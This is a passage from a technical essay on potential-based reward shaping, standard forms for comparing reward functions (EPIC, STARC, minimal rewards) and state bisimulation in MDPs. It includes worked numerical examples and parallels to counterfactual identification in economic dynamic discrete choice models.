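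If the demonstrator makes Boltzmann mistakes, their frequencies reveal how bad each mistake is, and v can stay in its own class. The problem is harder when a flawless demonstrator guides a fallible learner, because the learner needs to know how bad each mistake is and the demonstrations don't show it. Using the 0/−1 reward for that learner assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, which optimal behaviour can't confirm.

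## Whether different standard forms pick out the same states

Among rewards related by shaping, the advantage form gives the coarsest partition of states. Researchers have proposed several other ways to choose a representative from this class, mainly for comparing rewards, which does not involve bisimulation. If these methods give different partitions, anyone who chooses one for convenience also decides, perhaps without noticing, which states are equivalent.

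### Three rules for choosing a reward

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, wanted to measure how far a learned reward is from the intended one without training an agent on either. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because shaping can make equivalent rewards look very different. Their method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first converts each reward to a standard form:

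C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward in s for a random action and a random next state, and M is the average of m over random states. The conversion is potential shaping, with m plus a constant as the potential. If someone has shaped the reward with Φ, the term −Φ(s) appears in both R(s,a,s') and m(s), so subtracting m(s) removes it. The term γm(s') likewise removes γΦ(s'), and γM removes the remaining constant. EPIC then measures the correlation between the two standard forms, which ignores scale.

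Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the value of a policy instead. Pick any fixed policy π and shape the reward with Φ = V^π. The expected reward becomes

R(s,a) + γ · (the average of V^π over the next state) − V^π(s)

which is the advantage of a relative to π. The rule assigns this number to every possible next state, so it removes S'-redistribution as well as shaping, while EPIC removes only shaping. In their experiments π was the uniformly random policy. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states, and checked how well each distance tracked the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.86 for their rule and 0.78 for EPIC.

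Jenner and colleagues choose the smallest reward in the class, measured by the weighted sum of squared rewards over all possible transitions. For this reward, the weighted sum of rewards on transitions out of each state equals γ times the weighted sum on transitions into it. They call such a reward divergence-free, a term from vector calculus, where the divergence of a flow is the amount that leaves a point minus the amount that enters. Shaping terms correspond to gradients in this analogy.

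By their decomposition theorem, any reward splits uniquely into a divergence-free reward plus a shaping term. The two parts are perpendicular, meaning that the weighted products of their values on each transition add up to zero. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding a shaping term to a divergence-free reward can only increase the sum of squares, so each class has exactly one smallest member.

Physicists do something similar when they fix a gauge. Certain changes to the function that describes a physical system don't affect how the system moves, so physicists use whichever version makes the calculation easiest. A quantity that depends on which version they choose does not count as a physical property of the system.

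With uniform sampling and equal weights, the rules give the following rewards for actions a and b in the five-state example.

| State | Advantage form | Value of the random policy | Smallest reward | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, s2 and t | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1.2, −0.2) |
| v | (−3, 0) | (−1.5, 1.5) | (−1.5, 1.5) | (−2.2, 0.8) |
| u | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.7, −0.7) |

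All four columns give the classes {s1,s2,t}, {v} and {u}. The three new rules also give the same rewards, apart from a constant of 0.7 in EPIC. But this example is unusually simple because every action leads to u.

### A test for standard forms

For many purposes, the rule for choosing a standard form is a matter of convenience. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* considers an agent that must do well under the worst reward in a set. It illustrates two rules on a problem with two actions. One sets one of the rewards to zero, and the other centres the two rewards on zero. Under either rule, replacing every reward in the set with its standard form leaves each policy's worst-case return unchanged, provided the potential at the start is zero.

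*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that any reward in the class works for comparing policies, but the choice matters for other questions, such as how a policy would perform under different transition probabilities or what the reward's structure means. Whether states are bisimilar is a question about the reward's structure.

A rule gives the coarsest partition exactly when, for every reward in the class, the potential used to standardise that reward is equal on any two states that are bisimilar under that reward.

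Passing is enough because a potential that is constant on each of the advantage form's classes splits none of them. Applying the rule to the advantage form therefore gives an output with the coarsest partition. The rule gives the same output for the whole reward class, so this holds for any starting reward.

Passing is also necessary. If the potential differs between two bisimilar states for some reward, the standard form separates them, but the advantage form merges them.

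The random policy has the same value in bisimilar states, as does any policy that acts the same way in every state. For the random policy, this holds even if actions may have different names in different states, as long as the renaming is one-to-one, because choosing uniformly doesn't depend on names. Other policies can have different values in bisimilar states. If π picks a in s1 and b in s2, its values there are 0 and 1, and the standardised rewards are (0,1) and (−1,0), so the two states are no longer bisimilar. Skalse and colleagues also allow this policy, which is just as valid for their purpose. They prove that any two of their distances agree up to constant factors, and that each distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

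The advantage form doesn't meet their definition of a standard form, which requires the conversion to be linear. If it were linear, negating the rewards in s1 from (0,1) to (0,−1) would change the advantages from (−1,0) to (1,0). They become (0,−1) instead, because the best action changes. The rule that uses the random policy is linear, because that policy doesn't change with the reward, and it still gives the coarsest partition.

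Economists often use another family of rules. They choose action probabilities μ and a number g(s) for each state, then take the reward whose average under μ is g(s) in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that this condition picks out exactly one reward. If g is zero, that reward is the advantage relative to μ, so the rule matches the one in *STARC* with μ as the policy.

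A common special case gives zero reward to a reference action such as doing nothing, as in Rust's model of when to replace an engine. If the reference action is the same action a in every state, this amounts to shaping with the value of always choosing a, which gives the coarsest partition. Using the logarithm of a Boltzmann-like agent's action probabilities as the reward also gives the coarsest partition. This is shaping with a value that includes the agent's bonus for randomness, and bisimilar states have equal values of this kind too.

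Choosing a nonzero g can bring in evidence that behaviour doesn't provide. In medicine, records might show the average outcome for patients in each state under the care they received. Suppose similar records exist for the Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 in the five-state example. They would show an average reward of 0.73 in s1 and 4.73 in t. With those averages as g and the agent's own action probabilities as μ, the rule recovers the original rewards (0,1) and (4,5), so s1 and t separate again. This partition isn't the coarsest, but there is a reason for the finer distinction, because the outcome records measure the level of reward, which the agent's choices don't determine.

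### EPIC and transitions that never happen

EPIC fails the test. Suppose the five-state example also has two states, y and z, where both actions give no reward. Both actions lead to s1 from y and to t from z. The advantage form merges y and z because all their advantages are zero and they lead to s1 and t, which it has already merged.

With uniform sampling, and rewards that don't depend on the next state, m is 0.5 in s1, 4.5 in t and 0 in both y and z. The average of m over the seven states is 1, so the shared constant −γM is −0.5. EPIC therefore gives

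- y: 0 + 0.5 · 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.25
- z: 0 + 0.5 · 4.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.75

The two rewards differ by 2, so y and z are still not bisimilar. The random policy's values would have removed this difference, because they include the rewards that come one step later and are therefore 0.25 in y and 2.25 in z. EPIC's potential includes only the average immediate reward.

The partition also depends on the rewards given to transitions that can never happen. Shaping the original reward with V* gives a reward A₁ that equals the advantage A*(s,a) on every transition that can happen. A second reward, A₂, equals A*(s,a) for every next state, whether or not action a can lead there. The two rewards therefore differ only on impossible transitions. EPIC converts A₁ to the same standard form as the original reward, in which the rewards of y and z differ by 2. Under A₂, however, m is −0.5 in both s1 and t, so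 y and z get equal rewards and merge.

Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions deliberately, because they may become possible when someone deploys the agent in a different environment. That makes sense for comparing rewards across environments, but it is a strange basis for deciding which states are equivalent within one. Including them also causes trouble in practice, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), because EPIC then evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

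That paper's own method, DARD, uses the environment's transition probabilities for some of the averages. In this example it gives zero to both y and z, as one would want. But Skalse and colleagues point out that DARD's output is generally not a shaped version of its input and may rank policies in a different order than the input does. DARD therefore can't be used to pick a member of the class.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) shows that EPIC's conversion leaves some shaping in the reward if the current and next states come from different sampling distributions. This smaller defect does not change the partition, because the remaining shaping only adds the same constant to every reward.

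### The smallest reward and incoming transitions

The rule that picks the smallest reward fails for a different reason. Suppose there are four states, x, s, t and u, with γ = 0.5 and equal weights. In x the agent can go to s or u. Each of the other states has only one action, which leads to u.

| Transition | Original reward | Smallest reward | Advantage form |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to s | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
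| x to u | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| s to u | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| t to u | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u to u | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

The potentials 0.3, 1, 1.1 and 0.2 for x, s, t and u turn the original reward into the smallest one. The squares of its values sum to 0.1, compared with 0.25 for the advantage form and 2 for the original. The balance condition holds in every state. In s, for example, the outgoing 0.1 is half the incoming 0.2.

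Under the original reward, s and t are bisimilar, since both give 1 and lead to u. The smallest reward separates them, giving 0.1 in s and 0 in t. The two states differ only in that a transition leads into s and none leads into t. Raising the potential of s to 1.1 would bring its reward to 0, like that of t, but would also raise the reward for going from x to s from 0.2 to 0.25, which would increase the sum of squares. So this standard form has four classes, one more than the original reward and two more than the advantage form, which merges s, t and u.

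Jenner and colleagues stress that someone has to choose the weights, but no choice of positive weights would make s match t. Nothing leads into t, so its outgoing reward must be zero. If s matched t, its outgoing reward would be zero too. The balance in s would then make the reward from x to s zero, the balance in x would make the reward from x to u zero, and the balance in u would make the loop's reward zero. With every reward at zero, the agent would have no preference in x, but under the original reward it prefers s.

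Bisimulation compares only what can happen from a state onwards, while the smallest reward also depends on how the agent can get there. But if swapping some states leaves the whole model unchanged, including the weights and the incoming transitions, the smallest reward must have the same symmetry, because there is only one smallest reward. Mirror-image cells in such a grid therefore stay bisimilar.

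### When no single smallest model exists

Each of these rules has a single coarsest partition, but weighted automata don't always have one. Eisner gives an example in which the weights have the form m + n√−5, where m and n are whole numbers, and are multiplied along a path. States 1, 2 and 3 each have an arc for the letter a and an arc for the letter b, all leading to the same final state.

| State | Weight for a | Weight for b |
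|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 + √−5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 + 2√−5 |
| 3 | 1 − √−5 | 2 |

Dividing both weights in state 2 by 2, and moving the factor of 2 to the arc entering it, makes state 2 identical to state 1. Dividing by 1 + √−5 instead makes it identical to state 3. But states 1 and 3 can't merge, because turning 3 into 1 − √−5 would take a factor of (1 − √−5)/3, which isn't in this number system. Merging state 2 with either state 1 or state 3 reduces the automaton from five states to four, and neither choice is better. Eisner also proves that, for weights in general, even finding the smallest number of states is NP-complete.

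The example depends on weights not being freely divisible. If any complex number can be a weight, all three states merge and the automaton shrinks to three states. Rewards in an MDP are like freely divisible weights, except that they are added rather than multiplied. A potential can be any real number, and a further potential can always undo it. So if one potential merges s with t and another merges t with v, both shaped rewards can still be reshaped into the same advantage form, where all three states merge. Discounting doesn't prevent this, because moving an amount k out of a state adds γk to the transitions that lead in, and γk is also a real number. With γ below 1, V* always exists and is unique, so it can serve as the potential in every finite MDP.

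A unique coarsest partition may not exist if the designer cannot use every potential. Suppose the designer may give a nonzero potential to at most one state, and three states have rewards of (0,1), (4,5) and (9,10), with every action leading to u. Any two of these states can be merged, but all three cannot, so there is again no unique coarsest partition.

### How much remains arbitrary

Because a coarsest partition exists, one can define it without choosing a particular reward. Two states are equivalent if at least one reward in the class makes them bisimilar. The analogous definition fails for Eisner's automaton, because state 2 would be equivalent to states 1 and 3 but those two would not be equivalent to each other. Requiring states to be bisimilar under every reward in the class would leave no two non-terminal states equivalent, because some potential separates any such pair. The coarsest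 partition is thus a property of the class, like a gauge-invariant quantity in physics. The advantage form, the random policy's values and a fixed reference action are different ways of calculating it.

This agreement doesn't answer the objection about lasting health and lasting illness, the states p and q that give 1 and −1 forever. Every rule that passes the test merges them, because the advantage form does. The two rules that fail the test keep them apart: EPIC gives 0.5 in p and −0.5 in q, and the smallest reward gives 1/3 and −1/3. For someone who finds the merger disturbing, the stated reward or a record of outcomes is a better reason to keep p and q apart than either of these rules. The smallest reward separates p and q only because the choice in x leads to them, and the same dependence on incoming transitions made it separate s from t, which had identical rewards and identical futures.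 EPIC's answer again depends on the rewards for impossible transitions.

The metric remains arbitrary even among rules that pass the test. If we add a state to the five-state example with rewards of (1.5, 0), where both actions lead to u, its rewards under the advantage form are (0, −1.5). This puts it at distance 1.5 from s1, closer than v, which is at distance 2. With the random policy's values, its rewards are (0.75, −0.75), which puts it at distance 1.25 from s1, farther than v, which is at distance 1. An agent that copies the best action from the nearer state would therefore choose a in s1 under the advantage form and lose 1, but would correctly choose b with the random policy's values.

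## Whether equivalent rewards stay equivalent when the world changes

All the comparisons so far have held the transition probabilities fixed. Two rewards that have the same optimal policies under one set of transition probabilities may have different ones under another, depending on which transformation connects the rewards. "Equivalent" can therefore mean having the same optimal policies under particular transition probabilities or under all of them.

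### Formulas and stored numbers

Potential shaping preserves optimal policies under any transitions, provided the agent computes the reward as R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where s' is the state that actually comes next. If the agent instead stores one reward for each state and action, that reward includes an average of γΦ(s') over the old transitions, which can be wrong once the transitions change.

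The example with lasting health and lasting illness shows the difference. In x, action a leads to p, which is worth 2, and b leads to q, which is worth −2. Suppose the world changes so that a leads to q and b leads to p. With γ = 0.5, the actions in x now have the following returns.

| Reward the agent uses | a (now leads to q) | b (now leads to p) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 | 1 |
| Shaping formula with the old V* | −2 | 0 |
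| Old advantages, stored for each action | 0 | −2 |
| 0 for actions that were optimal, −1 for others | 0 | −1 |

Before the swap, a was better under all four rewards. After the swap, b is better by 2, but only the first two rewards give that answer. The stored advantages differ from the shaping formula only on transitions that were impossible before the swap, so the two were then related by S'-redistribution. The 0/−1 reward fails because the condition for optimality-preserving transformations averages over next states, so it depends on particular transition probabilities.

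The third theorem of Jenner and colleagues shows that, under one condition, shaping rewards are the only safe additions. They describe a designer's knowledge as a list of transitions that might be possible. An added reward F is safe if it keeps the optimal policies for every original reward and for all probabilities that use only transitions on the list. If F is not shaping, two endless paths from some state collect different totals of F. When the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, but adding F makes one path better than the other in a world where the agent can choose between them. The theorem's condition guarantees that such a world exists by requiring that different actions could lead to the different states that might follow a given state. Without this condition, other additions can be safe. For example, any addition is safe in a world with only one action, because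 the agent has no choice to make.

Shaping depends on the discount factor. If the agent's discount factor changes from γ to δ while the reward still contains γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the potentials no longer cancel. Each step leaves an extra (γ − δ)Φ(s'), so a less patient agent receives a bonus for visiting states with high potential. Behaviour may not determine which γ to use. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts a result by Magnac and Thesmar that choice frequencies cannot separate the discount factor from the rewards without restrictions on the agent's preferences.

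### How far a redistributed reward can drift

S'-redistribution can fail much more badly when a reward is learned under one set of transition probabilities and used under another. By Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues, for any choice of numbers for the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities have changed, some redistribution of the true reward has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards under the new probabilities.

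The proof is a pair of equations. Suppose an action used to lead to g or h with equal probability and had an expected reward of 2, and the probabilities are now 0.6 and 0.4. To make the new expected reward −100, the rewards r for g and r' for h must satisfy

0.5r + 0.5r' = 2 and 0.6r + 0.4r' = −100

The solution is r = −508 and r' = 512. Any two different lists of probabilities give two independent equations, so a solution always exists.

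We can therefore also infer almost nothing about the partition in the new world from the old behaviour. If the transition probabilities for every state and action changed even slightly, one redistributed reward would make all expected rewards zero and merge all the states, while another would make them all different and keep every state separate.

The theorem allows rewards of any size, and it needs large rewards when the probabilities change only slightly. If the rewards for g and h had to lie between 0 and 4, shifting a tenth of the probability from one to the other could change the expected reward by at most 0.4. This limit doesn't help with transitions that used to be impossible, since any reward in the allowed range is consistent with the old behaviour.

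Skalse and colleagues note that redistribution disappears if the reward may depend only on the state and action. This restriction still allows shaping in a form that can fail when the world changes. In a deterministic world, the action determines the next state, so one can write any shaped reward as a function of the state and action alone. The stored advantages in the table above are such a reward, and they gave the wrong answer after the swap.

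### What a merged state leaves out

When a new state is added, a quotient built from a shaped reward can fail to distinguish actions that the shaped reward itself still ranks correctly. Suppose someone computes the quotient of the five-state example under the advantage form, which merges s1, s2 and t, and then learns of a state w, where a leads to s1 and b leads to t, both for a reward of 0. Under the original reward, a is worth 0.5 in w and b is worth 2.5. The shaping formula, with the old V* and a potential of 0 for w, gives these two steps rewards of 0.5 and 2.5. Optimal behaviour afterwards adds nothing, so the ranking is still correct. But someone who kept only the quotient sees two actions that lead to the same class with the same reward, and cannot rank them.

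The three states still have the same advantages in the larger world, so merging them under the advantage form is still correct. The error arises because the merged quotient lacks the difference in potential between s1 and t, which is needed to compute the shaped rewards in w. The quotient of the original reward keeps s1 and t apart, so attaching w to it with rewards of 0 gives the right answer.

That quotient can also fail. If b in s2 started leading to t while b in s1 still led to u, s1 and s2 would no longer be bisimilar under the original reward. Adding a state that leads into old ones is safer than changing where the old ones lead, because whether states are bisimilar depends only on what can follow them.

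A designer who wrote the original reward knows what a reward of 0 in w means, but an observer who inferred the reward from choices does not, since (4,5) and (0,1) fit the behaviour in t equally well. If both steps out of w have a reward of 0, b is better by 2 under the first candidate, and the actions are equally good under the second. The effect of giving a new transition a reward of 0 therefore depends on which candidate the observer chose.

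Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, offers a general test for economic models. A normalisation is a rule that picks one model from each class of equivalent models. A prediction is independent of the normalisation only if it is the same for every model in the class. The observer's prediction about w fails this test. Gao adds that one cannot apply the test using the normalised model alone, because that model doesn't show which others are equivalent to it. Keeping only the quotient causes the same problem.

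### The same problem in economics

Economists face this problem whenever they use past choices to predict the effect of a new policy. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person or firm repeatedly picks one of a few actions, and random shocks make the choices vary. The rewards (payoffs, in economics) depend on the state and action. As with a Boltzmann-rational agent, the choices leave one potential per state undetermined.

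Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions depend on those potentials. Their condition for a change in the transitions follows from the shaping formula. Write Fₐ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, I for the identity matrix, and Φ for the list of potentials. Shaping adds −(I − γFₐ)Φ to the payoffs of a. After the transitions change to Gₐ, this addition is harmless only if some potential Ψ would produce it in the new world:

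(I − γFₐ)Φ = (I − γGₐ)Ψ for every action a

Any one action, say j, already determines Ψ. The other actions agree with it for every possible Φ exactly when

(I − γFₐ)(I − γFⱼ)⁻¹ = (I − γGₐ)(I − γGⱼ)⁻¹ for every action a

This holds, for example, when actions don't affect the next state before or after the change, since both sides then equal I. In the five-state example, both actions in s1 could start leading to t instead of u without changing which action is best there. If only a started leading to t, a would become the better action, but b would still have the higher stored advantage. The newsvendor's orders don't affect the next day's forecast, so a new pattern of forecasts leaves the best order for each forecast unchanged.

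Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the theory with a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. The firm pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 per period once it is established, and it receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. Economists can't recover all three numbers from the firm's choices, even if they know the operating profits, so they usually set one of them to zero. Setting the scrap value to zero gives an estimated entry cost of −0.5. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead gives an estimated entry cost of 113.5 and an estimated scrap value of 120.

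Both normalisations are forms of potential shaping. With γ = 0.95, the first set of numbers comes from giving a potential of 10 to every state in which the firm was active last period, and the second comes from giving those states a potential of −110. All versions predict the same choices until something changes. The table shows the probability, in percent, that an inactive firm enters when demand is low.

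| Change | True payoffs | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3 | 72.5 | 99.8 |
| All demand levels equally likely next period | 87.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 |

A fixed subsidy adds the same known amount to each version, so the predictions agree. The size of a percentage cut depends on the estimated entry cost. A ten percent cut is a large subsidy when the estimate is 113.5 but a small tax when the estimate is negative, so the prediction in the third column moves in the wrong direction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only three kinds of linear payoff change keep the predictions in agreement for every transition process: adding amounts fixed in advance, multiplying all payoffs by one number, and adding one number to all of them.

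The new demand process doesn't break the equivalence here because the potentials depend only on whether the firm was active, so their average after each action is the same under any demand process. A change in land prices can break it if the scrap value includes the price of the firm's land.

*Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) simulates that case by lowering the average land price by ten percent. At any given price, a firm should then be less likely to enter, because it can wait for cheaper land, and more likely to leave before its land loses value. The model with the scrap value set to zero predicts the opposite. At the old average price, its predicted probability of entry rises from 5.3 to 7.3 percent. The error arises because the estimated fixed cost includes the current scrap value minus the discounted average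 of next period's, calculated with the old price process, just as the stored advantages contained an average over old transitions.

Plausible limits on the payoffs narrow the range of predictions, but sometimes only slightly. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest assuming that none of the three quantities is negative. In the firm example, this rules out an entry cost of −0.5. But if the costs don't vary with demand, any entry cost from 0 to 113.5 still fits the choices.

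Outside evidence about the value of each state can fix the potential. Kalouptsidi and colleagues compared two models of American farmland use. The first set part of the payoff of not planting crops to zero, and the second used land prices to measure the value of each state. The price data led them to reject the zero restriction. Both models predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but for a change resembling a fertiliser tax, the first predicted more cropland and the second predicted less.

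The effect of adding an action is harder to predict than the effect of removing one. Removing an action keeps equivalent rewards equivalent if the other transitions stay the same. Adding one does so only if its payoffs and transitions are suitable combinations of those of existing actions, as with a coin toss between two existing actions.

When several agents interact, even a fixed subsidy may not keep rewards equivalent. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that rivals' choices affect a player much as transition probabilities do. Subsidising one firm changes its behaviour, and therefore the world its rivals face.

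### What each view can answer

This evidence most strongly supports using the stated reward, provided it was recorded as a function of the next state wherever the next state matters. The designer can then apply that reward in any world with the same states and compute which states are bisimilar there. A state-only reward has a similar advantage when it describes the task correctly. An observer who has only the old choices gets neither advantage, because calling one of the inferred rewards the stated one doesn't determine what it implies for new transitions.

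Someone who prefers to merge the most states can reply that a quotient is meant for only one set of transitions, so the agent can keep the full reward and recompute the advantage form whenever the transitions change. This works, but storing the full reward gives up some of the memory saved by using the smaller model. If the only changes are new states that lead into old ones, the agent can keep the quotient and record V* for each old state, which is also the remedy for a new action that leads to lasting illness.

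The view that only optimal behaviour counts is the least useful when the world changes. Its supporters can't work out the new optimal actions from the old 0/−1 reward. They need another reward or demonstrations from the new world, which means collecting evidence about the change instead of predicting its effects.

Standard forms also differ in whether they select the same reward when the transition probabilities change. The advantage form and the value of the random policy both depend on those probabilities, so a change can alter which reward they select. EPIC doesn't use them, so it selects the same reward in every world. The divergence-free form does too if its weights and list of allowed transitions stay fixed. EPIC and the divergence-free form are therefore useful for comparing rewards across worlds, but they are also the two rules that don't always give the coarsest partition.

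## Matching states across two world models

Transferring values from an old world model to a new one requires comparing states from different MDPs. Even if both models describe the same task, their rewards may differ by an added constant or a positive scale factor. Either difference can leave almost every state in one model with no bisimilar state in the other, although shifting or rescaling every reward within a single MDP that never terminates doesn't change which of its states are bisimilar.

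### The combined model

Bisimulation relates states within one MDP, so the usual way to compare two MDPs is to combine them into one. The combined MDP contains the states of both, keeps their rewards and transitions, and has no transitions between the two original MDPs. A state from one corresponds to a state from the other if both are in the same bisimulation class of the combined MDP. The two MDPs must have the same actions and discount factor.

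Even-Dar and Mansour use this construction in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* to test whether two whole MDPs are equivalent. Their algorithm reduces each MDP to its quotient and rejects equivalence if the quotients have different sizes. Otherwise, it combines the quotients and computes the partition of their combined states. No class can contain two states from the same quotient, because that quotient would already have merged them. The MDPs are therefore equivalent exactly when every class contains one state from each quotient. For the five-state example and an exact copy, each quotient has four states, and the eight states of the combined model form four pairs.

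The test takes polynomial time but requires exact equality. Even-Dar and Mansour prove that finding the smallest model equivalent up to a tolerance is NP-hard. A metric handles small differences without that search. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, credit Phillips with applying the bisimulation metric to a combined model to transfer policies. Tao, Xu and You instead apply the metric's formula directly to a state s of one MDP and a state s' of the other, comparing the rewards R₁(s,a) and R₂(s',a). This avoids computing distances within either model, and the distance still bounds the difference between the optimal values of s and s'.

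Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, use such distances to decide which actions to transfer from a small task's policy to a large task. The ordinary metric was too pessimistic for this, and less pessimistic variants transferred actions better. Castro and Precup's guarantee applies only to the small task's optimal policy, and according to Tao and colleagues it covers the effect of a single transferred action, not of following the policy for a long time. Tao and colleagues prove a bound for any policy. If the policy is optimal in its own model and each new state copies the closest old state, the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between a new state and the old state it copies.

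Homomorphisms also connect two systems. In *Using Homomorphisms to Transfer Options across Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Soni and Singh use them to reuse a learned policy in a more complex but related MDP. Taylor and colleagues define their metric within a single MDP but suggest using it to find the parts of a building plan that a ready-made single-room controller could handle.

All these comparisons require the two models' rewards to have the same unit and the same zero. The metric subtracts one model's rewards from the other's, and Taylor and colleagues' paper defines a homomorphism so that the two rewards must be equal. The paper also takes all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality". This holds within one MDP, where rescaling doesn't change the partition. But rescaling two MDPs separately involves a substantive assumption about how their rewards compare.

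### A copy with a different zero or unit

Suppose someone copies the five-state example and then changes the copy's rewards, either by doubling them or by adding 1.

| State | Original | Doubled copy | Copy plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| t | (4, 5) | (8, 10) | (5, 6) |
| v | (0, 3) | (0, 6) | (1, 4) |
| u | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

In the doubled copy, only u still has a partner in the original, and no state in the copy with 1 added has one. Adding 4 instead would give s1 in the copy the same rewards as t in the original, (4,5), but the two states still wouldn't match, because both lead to u, which would earn 4 forever in the copy and 0 forever in the original.

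In the combined model, adding 1 to every reward in the copy alone is potential shaping, with a potential of −2 in every state of the copy and 0 in the original. This potential is constant within each half, so it doesn't separate bisimilar states there, but it separates every state from its counterpart. Doubling the copy's rewards alone isn't a scaling of the combined model, since the original's rewards stay the same, and no potential can undo it, because it doubles the copy's advantages. It still preserves every optimal action, because no choice in the combined model involves a trade-off between rewards in the two halves.

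These mismatches can reduce the agent's reward. After the shift, every state is at distance 2 from its counterpart, and no state of the copy has a closer match, so the bound on the loss from transfer is 8. If the actions keep their names and the agent copies the action taken in each state's counterpart, it loses nothing. But Tao and colleagues also let the two models have different actions, and then match each action with the closest one in the other state. In t, the best action b earns 5. In the shifted copy of t, a earns 5 and b earns 6, so the closest match for t's b is the copy's a, and an agent that follows the match loses 1. In the doubled copy, a earns 8 and b earns 10, so a is again the closest match, and the agent loses 2.

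With the advantage form, every state has a partner again after the shift, because the shifted copy has the same advantages as the original. The same holds for any other potential, in either model. After the doubling, however, still only u has a partner, because the doubled copy has advantages of (−2,0) where the original has (−1,0), and (−6,0) in v.

Whether that is a failure depends on what an observer knows about β. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses b in s1 more often in the doubled copy than in the original. If the observer knows that β is the same in both models, the agent does behave differently in the two states, and the advantage form correctly distinguishes them. If β is unknown, the higher frequency could come from larger advantages or from a more reliable agent, because choice frequencies then determine only the product of β and the advantages.

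### Choosing a common unit

One remedy is to divide all the advantages in each model by that model's largest gap between the best and worst actions in any single state. The largest gap is in v for both models, and is 3 in the original and 6 in the doubled copy. After the division, s1, s2 and t have advantages (−1/3,0) and v has (−1,0) in both models, so all the states match. *STARC* similarly divides its standardised rewards by their overall size before comparing them.

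If we delete v from the copy, the other states are unaffected, because no action leads to v. But the largest gap in the copy is now the one in s1, s2 and t, and dividing by it gives those states (−1,0), which is what v has in the original. So s1 in the copy matches v in the original, and s1 in the original has no match. The wrong match is worse than the missing matches in the doubled copy, because a user who finds no match can at least tell that something is wrong.

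Other units also change when a state is missing from one model. Rescaling each model's rewards to run from 0 to 1 removes the effects of doubling the rewards and adding a constant, but not the effects of other potentials. If t is missing from the copy, however, the reward range shrinks from 5 to 3, s1 changes from (0, 0.2) to (0, 0.33), and only u still matches. A missing state does less damage if the advantages are divided by the average gap over all states. Without v, the average falls from 1.2 to 0.75, so s1 has −0.83 for action a in the original and −1.33 in the copy. These values don't match exactly, but the copy's s1 is still closer to the original's s1 than to v, which has −2.5. However, the average depends on how finely a model divides the world. Replacing v with ten identical states would raise the average gap to about 2.4 without changing the task. Averaging over the classes of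 the quotient avoids this, but deleting v still changes the unit.

With two actions, a rule that removes the unit must either use other states or fail to distinguish s1 from v. If a rule uses only a state's own advantages, and its result does not change when they all double or triple, it must give the same result for (−1,0) and (−3,0), since one is three times the other. The 0/−1 reward does not depend on the unit and is unaffected by the deletion, but it matches s1 with v in every version of the example. With three actions, a rule that uses only the state's own advantages can preserve some differences in size. For example, dividing by the largest gap in the state still distinguishes losses of 1 and 3 from losses of 1 and 2.

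One could also try every scale and keep the one that leaves the fewest states unmatched. This works for the copy without v. With the copy's rewards unchanged, every original state except v has a partner. Tripling them matches the copy's s1, s2 and t to the original's v, which leaves three original states unmatched. But if the original had only s1, v and u, and the copy only s1 and u, either scale would leave one original state unmatched, and the two models would provide no basis for choosing between the scales.

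### The same problem between persons

Economists and philosophers have long struggled to compare the utilities of different people because those utilities have no common unit. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility represents a person's preferences among lotteries. If someone is indifferent between tea for certain and an even chance of coffee or water, the utility of tea is halfway between those of the other two. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change any of these preferences, so the zero and the unit are arbitrary. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, who compares coffee with tea, and Bob, who compares beer with vodka. Given only their utility functions, the claim that the difference in utility is twice as great for Alice as for Bob has no meaning.

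Economists can add up gains across people with a common unit, even without a common zero. Comparing two MDPs in advantage form likewise requires only a common unit of reward. The advantage form has already removed the freedom to choose a separate potential for every state, which is larger than the freedom to choose a zero for each person.

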